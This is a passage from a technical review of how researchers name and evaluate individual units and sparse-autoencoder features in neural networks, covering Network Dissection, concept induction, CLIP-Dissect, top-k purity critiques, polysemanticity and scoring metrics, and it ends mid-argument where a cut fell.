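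Even so, 30% is a lot of features when an autoencoder has 73,728, as the main ones in this study did. If the 200 features that Korznikov and colleagues sampled were typical, about 22,000 features with randomly chosen encoder weights would have had a fairly accurate description. A researcher who searched them for a particular concept would have a good chance of finding a convincing example. Korznikov and colleagues therefore suspect that the large number of features inflates the concept-detection scores. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

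## What the list of permitted labels rules out

A majority vote gives every unit with any votes the best-supported label on the list, however poor that label is. If the right label isn't on the list, the unit's label will be wrong, though it can still score well above chance.

Suppose a hypothetical unit responds to water, but the probing set labels each photograph only by its main subject. The 1,000 pictures that activate the unit most show 450 boats, 350 swans and 200 bridges, so the vote labels the unit "boat". If the pictures also carried the label "water", it would match all 1,000. Adding "outdoor scene" instead would give the unit a name that is true of every picture but far too broad. Adding more pictures wouldn't help, because "boat" would still be the most common label.

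Li and colleagues' masked vote allowed only five names for each unit. Even the full list of 100 sub-classes in CIFAR-100 has no names for textures or camera angles, so a unit that responded to one of these would still be named after an animal, a plant or some other thing.

### Matching units to outlines

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a list of nearly 1,200 labels, covering scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. For most of these, the probing set marks which pixels show the thing named. The method, which is also the one behind the rotation test, uses a channel's whole grid of values instead of one number per picture:

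1. Run the network on every picture and find the value that only the top 0.5% of the channel's grid positions exceed.
2. Enlarge each grid to the size of its picture and mark the region above that value.
3. For each label, divide the area that the marked regions share with the labelled regions by the area that either covers, adding up both areas over all the pictures.
4. Give the unit the label with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

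Suppose people have outlined the objects in 1,000 pictures of 10,000 pixels each, or ten million pixels in all. The unit's regions then cover 50,000 pixels. If lamps cover 30,000 pixels and the two share 10,000, the score is

10,000 ÷ (50,000 + 30,000 − 10,000) = 0.14

and "lamp" passes easily. It would still just reach 0.04 with about 3,080 shared pixels. In that case 94% of the unit's region would show something other than a lamp, and the unit would miss 90% of the lamp area.

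A cut-off of 0.04 is therefore too low to show that a unit detects lamps and little else, but it is well above chance. A region placed at random would share about 150 pixels with the lamps and score 0.002.

The cut-off also unintentionally removes labels that cover too many or too few pixels. The unit's region always covers 0.5% of the pixels, so a label covering more than 12.5% can't score above 0.04, even if the whole region lies inside it. If sky covers a fifth of the pixels in a set, a perfect sky detector would score at most 0.025. Labels covering less than 0.02% of the pixels can't pass either.

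Bau and colleagues reply that their results don't depend on the threshold, because changing it changes the number of named units in every network but not the networks' ranking. This is a good defence of their main use of the method, which is to compare networks, but it doesn't show that a particular unit with a score of 0.05 deserves its name.

They also asked people whether each label described most of the 15 picture regions that activated a unit most strongly. In the last convolutional layer of one network, people accepted 71% of the labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the labels and 82% of the human descriptions. Both comparisons cover only units that people had been able to describe. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor first-layer result to the list, whose colour and texture labels were adequate for only a minority of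 those units.

### Two million candidate labels

One response is to make the list much longer. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) takes its labels from a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. Its method, concept induction, uses a program to search for a description that fits one group of examples but not another.

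They applied it to a late layer of 64 units in a network that recognises ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. For each unit, the first group contained the pictures that gave at least 80% of its maximum activation, and the second contained those that gave at most 20%. Each picture came with a list of the objects it showed, and the program linked these objects to the Wikipedia classes. It then chose the class, or pair of classes, that sorted the most pictures into the correct group.

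Fourteen units were never active. The other 50 all received names that sorted at least 96% of their pictures correctly. Dalal and colleagues then searched Google Images for each name and showed the results to the network. They confirmed a name if at least 80% of its new pictures activated the unit, and only 20 of the 50 names passed. The name "plank, casserole" had sorted 99.8% of the original pictures correctly, but its unit was active for 3.8% of the new matching pictures and 3.9% of the others.

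A useless name can have a high sorting score. If ten pictures activate a unit strongly and 990 activate it weakly, a name that fits no picture sorts 99% of them correctly. With two million classes to choose from, the program can easily find names that fit very few pictures. Some of the 30 rejected names may still have been reasonable, since an image search for "plank, casserole" is unlikely to return ordinary photographs of kitchens.

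One of the 20 confirmed names was "cross_walk". The unit with that name was active for 165 of 186 crosswalk pictures (88.7%), and for 28.9% of the pictures found with other units' names. "Active" here must mean any activation above zero, because the 2023 paper gives a cut-off of 8.72, yet in a further test 91% of crosswalk pictures count as active with a median activation of 4.13.

Even with these figures, the unit isn't a reliable crosswalk detector. If 5% of the input pictures show crosswalks, only about 14% of the pictures that activate the unit will show one.

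The rule for confirming names also ignores the unit's response to other pictures. It accepted "central_reservation", the strip between the two sides of a main road, for a unit that was active for 95.5% of matching pictures and 85.0% of the rest. A follow-up test on pictures held back from the first test checked whether matching pictures produced higher activations than others. Of the 20 names, all but "building" passed.

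In *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler repeated the procedure with five sets of scenes. Between 15 and 19 names passed both tests for each of four sets, but only seven did for the largest, which had 50 kinds of scene. The follow-up test was needed to reject the name "Counter and Bulletin board", which passed the 80% rule even though its unit was active for 97.5% of matching pictures and 96.9% of others.

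### Error margins

Dalal and colleagues later gave each name an *error margin*, the share of pictures without the named thing that activate the unit above a chosen level. They estimated the margins from image-search results and checked them on 1,050 photographs of scenes, after paying people to add missing labels. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, give these figures for pictures without a crosswalk:

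| Activation of the "cross_walk" unit | Image-search results | Scene photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 28.2% | 21.5% |
| Above 20% of maximum | 6.8% | 16.4% |
| Above 40% of maximum | 1.5% | 9.8% |
| Above 60% of maximum | 0.5% | 2.9% |

Raising the cut-off makes false alarms rarer in both collections. But at the three higher cut-offs, the scene photographs produced two to six times as many false alarms as the margin allowed. This is likely because the image-search results came from searches for the other units' names, many of which were household objects such as teapots and soap dishes. A street without a crosswalk is much easier to mistake for a crosswalk than these objects are, and such streets may be more common among the scene photographs. An error margin therefore depends on which other labels supplied the comparison pictures.

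Dalal and colleagues conclude that the margins generally hold or improve for the scene photographs. Many did improve, including the one for "building", but the overall test is weaker than it looks. At each cut-off, they compared 33 names, kept the 13 to 23 for which the two collections differed significantly, and then tested whether those names differed as a group, which was likely because they had been chosen for showing a difference.

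### Words instead of labelled pictures

Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect does not require labelled pictures, because it uses CLIP to score how well each candidate word fits the pictures that activate a unit most strongly. The candidates are usually the 20,000 most common English words.

To see how much the list matters, they varied it in their test on the output units of an ImageNet classifier. A language model measured how close each chosen name was in meaning to the correct one, with 1 for a perfect match:

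| Candidate labels | Average similarity to the correct name |
|---|---|
| 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common words | 0.47 |
| 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
| The classifier's 1,000 class names | 0.97 |

Longer lists of common words gave better names. A list one-twentieth as long did far better because it contained the right words, but nobody has such a list for hidden units.

Because CLIP-Dissect keeps its list of words separate from its pictures, it can also give a unit a label for something the pictures don't show. When Oikarinen and Weng used CIFAR-100 pictures, which include no dogs, it still found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed units. A majority vote could not have found these breeds, because it can only choose labels that appear in the probing set.

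The method is less convincing for the network in the crosswalk example. Dalal and colleagues named its units with concept induction, with CLIP-Dissect, and with the language model GPT-4, which proposed names after reading the lists of objects in strongly and weakly activating pictures. They then tested each name on image-search results. The crosswalk unit received three different names:

| Method | Name | Active for matching pictures | Active for other pictures |
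|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | cross_walk | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4 | Street Scene | 92.1% | 29.9% |
| CLIP-Dissect | restaurants | 32.1% | 33.9% |

The test rules out "restaurants", but it can't distinguish between the other two names because crosswalks are found on streets. To separate them, an experimenter would need pictures of streets without crosswalks. GPT-4 had confirmed names for 27 units, concept induction for 20 and CLIP-Dissect for eight. But many of GPT-4's names were broad and several units shared them, so it had only 14 different confirmed names, compared with 19 for concept induction.

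Even an open-ended vocabulary has practical limits. *LINE* uses a language model to keep proposing new names, starting from the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It reports that a newly proposed name beat the starting ones for 25% of units on average. For example, one unit's label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". Some of these improvements may be due to chance, since each score is an average over only five generated pictures. The starting names also affect what the search finds. In one case, none of them related to graduation clothes, and the search never found that feature.

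*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes a method that uses a model, instead of people, to outline the things named in a list of words. The model needs a separate grid of scores for each word, so the list can only be as long as memory allows. For 10,000 words and a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the grids would take about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per score. Words missing from the list can also affect the method's results.

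### What a longer list costs

A longer list is more likely to contain the right name, but also more likely to contain a wrong name that fits by chance. Yan and colleagues calculate how large this second effect can be by treating naming as machine learning in reverse. Naming searches for a label that matches a fixed unit, whereas training searches for a network that matches fixed labels. Each candidate label is a hypothesis about the unit, and the probing set is the data used to test it.

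Their result compares the chosen label with the best label on the list, where "best" means the highest score on an unlimited supply of similar pictures. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true score of the chosen label ≥ true score of the best label − 2r

The size of r depends on how the experimenter scores the labels. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of pictures on which the unit and the label agree, either because the unit is active and the label is present or because neither is the case. For accuracy,

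r = √(ln(2M ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

where M is the number of candidate labels and n is the number of randomly sampled pictures. With 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, the chosen label's accuracy could fall short of the best label's by at most:

| Candidate labels | Largest shortfall (2r) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 percentage points |
| 20,000 | 5.2 percentage points |
| 2,000,000 | 6.0 percentage points |

Making the list 20,000 times longer increases the possible shortfall by only about half, because the shortfall grows with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length. The number of pictures matters more, since using four times as many halves the possible shortfall. About 22,000 pictures would bring the possible shortfall for the longest list back to 4.1 points.

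Accuracy is a poor score for rare labels, so this may understate the drawbacks of long lists. If a unit is active for 1% of pictures and a label applies to a different 1%, the two still agree on 98%. A shortfall of four points could therefore be the difference between a perfect name and a completely wrong one. "Plank, casserole" was also accepted on the basis of a kind of accuracy.

Coverage avoids this problem but needs far more data, because it uses only the pictures that have the label. CIFAR-100 has 100 test pictures of each sub-class, and with n = 100 the largest shortfall rises from 4.1 to 41 percentage points. Reducing it to 4.1 again would take 10,000 pictures of each sub-class, or a million in total.

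ROC-AUC has almost the same problem with rare labels. The error in purity depends on how many pictures activate the unit, and the error in the overlap score depends on how many activate the unit or have the label, so a rare label affects these two scores less. Yan and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with a label that applied to 0.1% of inputs, where errors in coverage and ROC-AUC were much larger than errors in purity and overlap. The formulas give upper limits on these errors, which are typically smaller.

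None of this helps when the right name is missing from the list. The chosen label is guaranteed only to be nearly as good as the best one there, and for the water unit the best one may still be "boat".

### Returning several labels

Yan and colleagues also propose giving each unit a set of possible names, using a standard statistical technique called the bootstrap:

1. Draw pictures at random from the probing set until the new set is as large as the original. The same picture can appear more than once.
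2. Name the unit using the new set.
3. Repeat both steps 100 times and count how often each name wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent name, add names to the unit's set until they account for at least 95 of the 100 results.

The network doesn't have to process the pictures again for each repetition, so in one test 100 repetitions added only about 30% to the running time of CLIP-Dissect.

A single name can hide how much a unit's label varies between repetitions. For units in a ResNet-50, the most frequent name was chosen in an average of 67% of repetitions with CLIP-Dissect and 79% with Network Dissection. It took an average of 3.1 names to cover 90% of the results for CLIP-Dissect and 2.1 for Network Dissection. Network Dissection was much less stable in another network, ConvNeXt, where it needed seven names.

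Yan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right name. They assume that this name is on the list and that its true score is higher than every other name's by some margin. They also treat the repetitions as independent, although all use the same original pictures. If those pictures are misleading, the same mistake can occur in every repetition.

A stable name can still be wrong. "Boat" leads "swan" by 100 votes out of 1,000 at the water unit, so it would win nearly every repetition and be the only name in the set. If the lead were smaller, the set would contain both names, which might prompt someone to look for what the pictures have in common.

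### Giving no label

A labelling method can leave a unit unnamed when no candidate fits well enough, instead of forcing a choice. Network Dissection does this when the best score falls below its cut-off of 0.04, and concept induction does it when a name fails on new pictures. An experimenter could use the shuffled-label test to set the cut-off.

How many units keep their names depends heavily on the standard. Of the 50 active units that Dalal and colleagues named, 20 were activated by at least 80% of matching pictures. If the experimenter also required that fewer than 30% of other pictures activate the unit, only three would remain: "cross_walk", "mountain, bushes" and "open_fireplace, coffee_table". The experimenter should also report the other 47, listing them as "no label on this list fits" rather than "no meaning", because they may still respond consistently to something.

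## Why the strongest inputs can misdescribe a unit

A label on the list can fit nearly all of a unit's strongest inputs and still describe the unit badly. These inputs are a tiny and unusual part of the probing set, and the unit may respond quite differently to the rest.

### The 60-picture rule

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou and colleagues took the 60 pictures that activated each unit most and kept only the region of each picture that caused the activation. They then asked paid workers to describe the common theme in their own words, mark the pictures that didn't fit it, and choose one of six types for the theme, from simple colours to whole scenes. They also included three pictures with strongly negative scores, which workers had to mark as not fitting before they could submit an answer.

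A unit's purity was the share of its 60 strongest pictures that fitted the theme. Zhou and colleagues analysed the themes only of units with purity above 75%, which were about 60% of the units in each layer. Later researchers treated this filter as a definition, counting a unit as a lamp detector if more than 75% of its 60 strongest pictures show lamps.

The rule is easy to pass because the workers choose the theme after seeing the pictures. If "lamp" fits only 40 of the 60, they can choose "lighting", which may fit 50. The rule also doesn't cover lamps outside the top 60. Zhou and colleagues noticed that six of their units each detected a particular type of lamp, so "lamp" is too broad a name for any of them.

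Besides using the 60 pictures, they tested units on scene photographs in which people had outlined every object. They measured purity and coverage over a range of cut-offs and found that many units located their objects well.

### The butterfly unit

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested the rule on AlexNet. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network, kept the 721,536 it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers. They then applied the top-k rule with k = 60, using ImageNet's 1,000 class labels as the candidates instead of asking people for themes.

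Unit 1199 in the layer called fc6 passes easily as a detector of Monarch butterflies. The collection has 1,241 pictures of Monarchs, and the published figures give the following results at three cut-offs:

| Pictures that count as active | Monarchs | Other pictures | Purity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 strongest | 59 | 1 | 98% | 4.8% |
| 100 strongest | 95 | 5 | 95% | 7.7% |
| Any activation above zero | 1,169 | over 120,000 | under 1% | 94% |

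The other 72 Monarchs don't activate the unit at all. The Monarchs that do activate it are spread over its whole range, with an average activation of 39 and a maximum of 95. About 17% of the pictures without Monarchs also activate it to some degree.

Gale and colleagues compared purity with several stricter measures. The strictest requires every picture of a class to activate the unit more than any picture from another class does, and no unit met it. A looser version measures the share of a class's pictures that activate the unit more than any picture from another class does. The highest share was 8%, for another Monarch unit whose top-60 purity was 97%.

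They also calculated *informedness*:

informedness = coverage − share of other pictures that activate the unit

The measure is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit that is active equally often for the class and for everything else. The study scored each unit using the class and cut-off that gave the highest value. Unit 1199 scored 0.82, and the highest-scoring unit, which also responded to Monarchs, scored 0.91. Yet the study reports that, for both units, more than 99% of the pictures above the cut-off were not Monarchs. For every unit tested, at least 96% of the pictures above the cut-off were outside the chosen class. The study concludes that networks of this kind don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

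### How much of the criticism holds up

The 99% figure mostly reflects how rare Monarchs are. They make up 0.17% of the pictures, so by Bayes' rule even a good detector would have low purity. Suppose a unit is active for 90% of Monarchs and only 1% of other pictures. It would then be active for 1,117 Monarchs and about 7,200 other pictures, so 87% of the pictures that activate it wouldn't show Monarchs. If the collection had equal numbers of Monarchs and other pictures, that share would be about 1%. In the real collection, the unit could be active for no more than one in 645 of the other pictures if at least half the pictures that activate it are to show Monarchs.

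The choice of cut-off makes this worse. Informedness ignores base rates, so it leads to a low cut-off that includes most Monarchs and many other pictures. Gale and colleagues then judged the result by the share of wrong pictures, which depends heavily on base rates. A higher cut-off would have given a much lower share, as the top rows of the table show.

The figure is also slightly too high to be consistent with the other results. Unit 1199 is inactive for 72 Monarchs, so its coverage is at most 94.2%. Its informedness is 0.82, so it can be active for at most 12.2% of other pictures, or about 88,000. At most 98.7% of the pictures that activate it would then be wrong.

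The low coverage among the 60 strongest pictures isn't good evidence against the unit either. Sixty pictures can include at most 60 of the 1,241 Monarchs, so a perfect detector would have a coverage of 4.8% too. The 8% result is more informative, but it depends on a single picture. A photograph labelled "daisy" with a Monarch on the flower could rank above most of the Monarch pictures and end the count.

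The spread of activations is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on how many Monarchs the collection contains. Many Monarchs activate the unit only moderately and some don't activate it at all, while one in six of the other pictures activates it. None of this is visible in the 60 pictures that activate the unit most strongly. Gale and colleagues suggest that the unit responds to unknown features that are weakly correlated with Monarchs. An informedness of 0.82 suggests a strong relationship between the unit and Monarchs, but the unit may well respond to something other than Monarchs themselves.

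They accept that the standard for calling a unit a detector is partly a matter of terminology. One moderate standard they mention requires that, at some cut-off, the unit is active for most of the class and makes more correct detections than false ones. The published scores don't show whether unit 1199 meets this standard, because they cover cut-offs with very high purity and the one with the highest informedness, but not the range in between.

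### Comparing the top-k rule with other methods

Averages over all of a class's pictures can mislead as much as the strongest inputs. Gale and colleagues also tested a measure of selectivity based on averages:

(class average − average for all other pictures) ÷ (class average + average for all other pictures)

A score of 0.9 means the class average is 19 times the average for everything else. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of 2,239 units scored above 0.9, but only 14 had a top-60 purity above 90%. One unit scored 0.94 for a class that supplied only 11 of the 100 pictures that activated the unit most strongly.

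The measure reaches its maximum of 1 even if just one picture of a class activates the unit and nothing else does. It can also be nearly as high for a second, unrelated class. One unit scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but the most common label among the pictures that activated it most was "orangutan", at 14%. The average rule and the top-k rule would therefore give this unit different names, and neither name is convincing.

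Synthetic pictures didn't resolve such disagreements. Gale and colleagues generated pictures to activate each unit as strongly as possible, and asked volunteers whether each unit's pictures had an object in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59% of output units but only 3% of units in fc6. For that 3%, the object they named matched the class of the strongest real photograph in just 23% of cases. The volunteers had to answer no if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture, so the other units may still have had a consistent pattern.

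They also examined 49 units that Network Dissection, the method that matches units to outlines, had labelled "bus" in three other networks. They tested the units on 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 300 of which showed buses. All 49 units had a higher average activation for buses than for other pictures, but none had more than 58 buses among the 100 pictures that activated it most strongly. Two of the units were each active for 99% of buses. One of them was also active for 49% of other pictures, and 53 of its top 100 pictures showed buses. The other was also active for 82% of other pictures, and none of its top 100 showed a bus.

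That last unit's label is doubtful for ImageNet pictures, but the comparison is imperfect because Network Dissection scores regions within a picture, while ImageNet gives each picture one class. A street scene labelled "traffic light" could contain a bus and still count as a mistake.

### One unit, several text collections

The strongest inputs also depend on which inputs the experimenter supplies. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that represents each sentence as a list of activations. They found that a unit can seem to stand for one simple concept when it responds to something much more complicated. Its strongest sentences may show one clear pattern in one text collection and a completely different pattern in another. The same happens with weighted sums of several units' activations.

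Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. Each sentence in a collection can be pictured as a point in space, with similar sentences close together. A unit's strongest inputs are the points furthest out in one direction. These points are often near each other, so the sentences are alike even if the direction has no meaning of its own. Another collection has different sentences at its edge, so its strongest inputs have a different pattern in common. This matters because most collections cover only a narrow range of possible sentences.

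Oikarinen and colleagues suggest as a further reason that the study looked only at highly activating inputs. A concept that fits the strongest sentences in one collection could have failed in that same collection if the study had also checked the weaker ones.

An experimenter who has labelled a unit using one set of pictures can repeat the vote on another set. If "rose" wins on CIFAR-100 but "brick wall" wins on photographs of streets, the label "rose" was at best incomplete.

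### Units that respond to unrelated things

Some units respond to several different things even within one collection. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two such units from the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50. One was highly active for lipstick and wild boars, and the other for clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Clock faces and combination locks may count as one thing because both have a round dial, but the birds are harder to group with them.

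Researchers call a unit's response to several unrelated things *polysemanticity*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, attributes it to limits on what a network can represent and to *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Suppose one unit responds to boars and lipstick, and another to lipstick and spoons. The picture shows a boar if only the first is active, a spoon if only the second is, and lipstick if both are. Two units can therefore represent three things, as long as boars and spoons rarely appear together.

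*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites evidence that a unit's random starting weights can also give it several meanings, even when the network has enough units for each meaning to have its own.

That study also tried to measure how common the problem is. For each class of text, it selected the 30% of units in the language model GPT-2 that were most active, and it treated any unit selected for more than one class as having several meanings. For positive and negative film reviews, the overlap was more than 60%. This figure probably overstates the problem, because two random selections of 30% would already overlap by 30%, and a unit that is highly active for all film reviews would count even if it had one clear meaning.

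A unit's second meaning can be absent from its strongest inputs. For example, a hypothetical unit might have activations between 8 and 10 for 100 pictures of boars, between 5 and 7 for 100 pictures of lipstick, and zero for everything else in the probing set. The 60 strongest pictures all show boars, so the top-k rule labels the unit "wild boar" with a purity of 100%, even though half the pictures that activate it show lipstick.

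A similar shift can occur within what looks like one concept. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) generated pictures that activated one feature to different degrees. At low activations, the pictures tended to show green surfaces with line markings, like a tennis court, often without a clear ball. At high activations, they consistently showed a tennis ball, with more varied surroundings. "Tennis ball" fits the pictures with the highest activations, but "tennis" might better describe the whole range.

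Whether a unit has one meaning or several can also depend on the available words. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a unit that responds to both donuts and carrots, which seems a clear case of two meanings. But the paper also notes that "airplane" and "airport" could be two concepts or one, "aviation".

One remedy is to give a unit more than one name. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) does this for language models:

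1. Choose texts at several levels within the upper part of the unit's range, not just the very strongest.
2. Convert each text to a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Sort the texts into k groups of similar meaning.
4. Name each group separately.

For the invented unit, this could give both "wild boar" and "lipstick" if the chosen levels extend down to the lipsticks. The experimenter has to choose k in advance, so even a unit with one meaning will be split into k groups, and someone must check whether the groups' names differ in meaning.

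Many studies still rely on the strongest inputs. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) shows a vision-language model the 20 pictures that activate a unit most, with heat maps showing where in each picture the unit is active, and asks whether the unit responds to one feature or to several unrelated ones. The study checks these judgements with a prediction task on held-out examples, a useful safeguard. But for the invented unit, the 20 strongest pictures would show only boars.

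### Labels that are too broad

Purity can't reveal that a label is too broad. The reason is in its formula:

purity = active pictures with the label ÷ all active pictures

The bottom number depends only on the unit. A broader label can add pictures to the top number but can't remove any, so purity rises or stays the same. In the example with six animals, the "pets" unit is active for two dogs and a cat, so "pet", "animal" and "thing" all have a purity of 100%. Only the bear, the monkey and the flamingo show that "animal" is wrong, and they aren't among the unit's strongest inputs.

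This example led Oikarinen and colleagues to devise two tests that alter the labels. The *missing-labels test* removes the correct label from a random half of the pictures that have it, and the *extra-labels test* adds the label to random other pictures until twice as many have it. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

Take 10,000 pictures and an ideal unit that is active for exactly the 100 pictures with its label:

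| Score | Correct label | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Coverage | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 99.5% | 99% |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Overlap | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Overlap here counts whole pictures instead of pixels. Accuracy hardly changes because the label is rare.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on 18 scores, using real units from image and language models as well as simulated ideal units. To pass, a score had to fall by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units in every test. Five scores passed:

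- F1
- overlap
- correlation between the unit's activation and the label
- cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first
- the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines purity and coverage over many cut-offs

Most of the other scores failed because they work poorly on rare labels. When a label applied to at least a tenth of the inputs, purity was the only score that clearly failed the simulated extra-labels test. ROC-AUC fell by 0.08 when the label applied to a tenth of the inputs, but by only 0.0008 when it applied to one in a thousand.

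Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with natural categories, since real ones aren't random sets of pictures. They replaced each ImageNet class with the smallest broader category that contained it. Purity again didn't fall for any unit, while F1 fell for 99.8% of them.

Passing both tests doesn't guarantee that a score is good. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one network, cosine similarity became much worse at picking out correct labels, falling from 0.90 to 0.04, where 1 is perfect. The other scores didn't change. Adding a constant doesn't change which inputs activate a unit most, so correlation is the safer choice. Correlation also did best on units with known labels, averaging 0.88, well ahead of purity. F1 averaged 0.81, barely ahead of coverage, even though coverage fails the missing-labels test.

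The label "Monarch butterfly" is too broad for the butterfly unit because some Monarchs don't activate it, and too narrow because many pictures of other things do. Neither problem shows up in the 60 pictures that activate the unit most strongly.

### Adding weaker inputs

People look mainly at the strongest inputs because it saves time. If a label applies to one picture in a thousand, someone checking random pictures will spend nearly all their time on pictures it doesn't apply to.

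A common compromise is to combine some of the strongest inputs with some random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this with 25 of each, and correlation then failed the extra-labels test. If a label applies to 1% of pictures, doubling the number of labelled pictures adds the label to another 1%. There is only a 22% chance that the 25 random pictures include any of these, so the score usually can't fall. In the simulation it fell for 22.6% of units.

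Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) use importance sampling instead in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They show people the more informative pictures more often, then correct for this in the score. If one picture is ten times as likely to appear as another, each answer about it counts one-tenth as much. The weighted score estimates how well a label fits the unit over all inputs, at about a thirtieth of the cost of choosing pictures with equal probability.

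### Feature sensitivity

A unit may also fail to respond to inputs that closely resemble its strongest ones. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this for features from sparse autoencoders. Their method doesn't need a name for the feature:

1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the feature, including the ten strongest.
2. Ask a language model to write ten new texts with the same kind of content.
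3. Measure the share of new texts that activate the feature, which is its *sensitivity*.

Sensitivity is a kind of coverage measured on texts similar to the known examples instead of on everything with a given label. Low coverage can mean that the name is too broad, but sensitivity doesn't depend on a name, so low sensitivity suggests a gap in the feature itself.

Tian and colleagues applied the method to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. Most features that looked easy to interpret therefore also responded reliably. Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, since a feature that responds to 70% of suitable texts has a 15% chance of responding to five or fewer out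 of ten.

To check whether the new texts resembled the originals, people compared them with examples that activated the feature, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. The failures therefore seem to come mostly from the features rather than from poor imitations.

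One known cause is *feature absorption*, which can happen when one feature covers a broad topic and another covers part of it. A text about algebra should activate both a "mathematics" feature and an "algebra" feature. But training penalises an autoencoder for having many active features, so it may learn to keep the "mathematics" feature inactive whenever the "algebra" feature is active. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes this as a failure to learn the hierarchy of concepts. The strongest inputs of the "mathematics" feature would all be about mathematics, and they would not show that the feature fails to respond to algebra.

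Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with about a million. Absorption may explain part of the decline, because larger autoencoders tend to have more of the specific features that can replace a broad one.

Tian and colleagues excluded from these averages features that were active too rarely to supply 15 examples and features that often stopped responding when the text was shortened. In the largest autoencoders, this removed 79% of the features, so the results apply mainly to common features that depend on only a few nearby words.

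## When the vote finds nothing

Sometimes no unit wins a clear label, and it is tempting to conclude that the network has not learned the concept. Li and colleagues drew this conclusion about their control network, whose units did not compete. It scored near the stated chance level on CIFAR-100 and far below it on the small ImageNet set, "implying no sub-class concepts emerges". The inference needs four premises:

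1. The control network's units scored no better than units with no information would.
2. If the units score at chance, none of them responds differently to different sub-classes.
3. If no single unit in a layer distinguishes the sub-classes, the layer as a whole doesn't either.
4. If the penultimate layer doesn't distinguish them, no other part of the network does.

The first premise is doubtful, because the CIFAR-100 scores varied too much between runs for all three to be chance results, and the ImageNet score was too low to be a sensible baseline. Even if it were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because each of the other three premises can be false.

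### One unit can win every picture

The control network kept the max pooling, so its flower score was the highest activation among the five flower units. When training raises that score for a flower picture, it adjusts the incoming weights of only the unit with the highest activation. The other four units' activations change only through the earlier layers. If one unit starts with a slightly higher activation than the others for most flower pictures, it gets most of the adjustments, and the gap may grow until that unit has the highest activation for every flower picture.

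Suppose this happens, and the winning unit's activation is between 9 and 10 for roses and between 6 and 8 for other flowers. Any cut-off between 8 and 9 then separates roses perfectly from the other flowers. Yet the unit's list contains 100 votes for each of the five flowers, so the vote is a five-way tie and any name is right for 20% of the pictures. The other four units have empty lists, even if one of them responds only to tulips.

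This is only a possible mechanism. Li and colleagues don't report how many units won pictures in the control network. The opposite could also happen, with different units starting ahead for different flowers and each staying ahead for its own.

The closest evidence comes from a network that added its units' outputs together instead of taking the maximum. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020), in *Subclass Distillation*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five and trained a network to tell the groups apart. The network had ten outputs, five per group, and nothing in its training encouraged it to use them all. Müller and colleagues observed that some outputs could "die". They then added a training term that spreads the pictures over the outputs:

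| | Without the extra term | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the two groups | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Accuracy on the ten classes, best one-to-one assignment | 39.3% | 64.6% |
| Evenness of use (entropy, maximum 3.32 bits) | 1.87 bits | 3.19 bits |

An evenness of 1.87 bits is equivalent to using 3.7 outputs equally, and 3.19 bits to using 9.1. In a one-to-one assignment, each output can be right for only one class, so a network that used just four outputs could score at most 40%, however well its earlier layers separated the ten classes. The 39.3% may therefore reflect unused outputs more than a failure to learn the classes. The higher score doesn't confirm this, because the extra term may also have changed what the network learned.

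### Two units that succeed together

The third premise fails in an even simpler way. Here are two invented units and four pictures:

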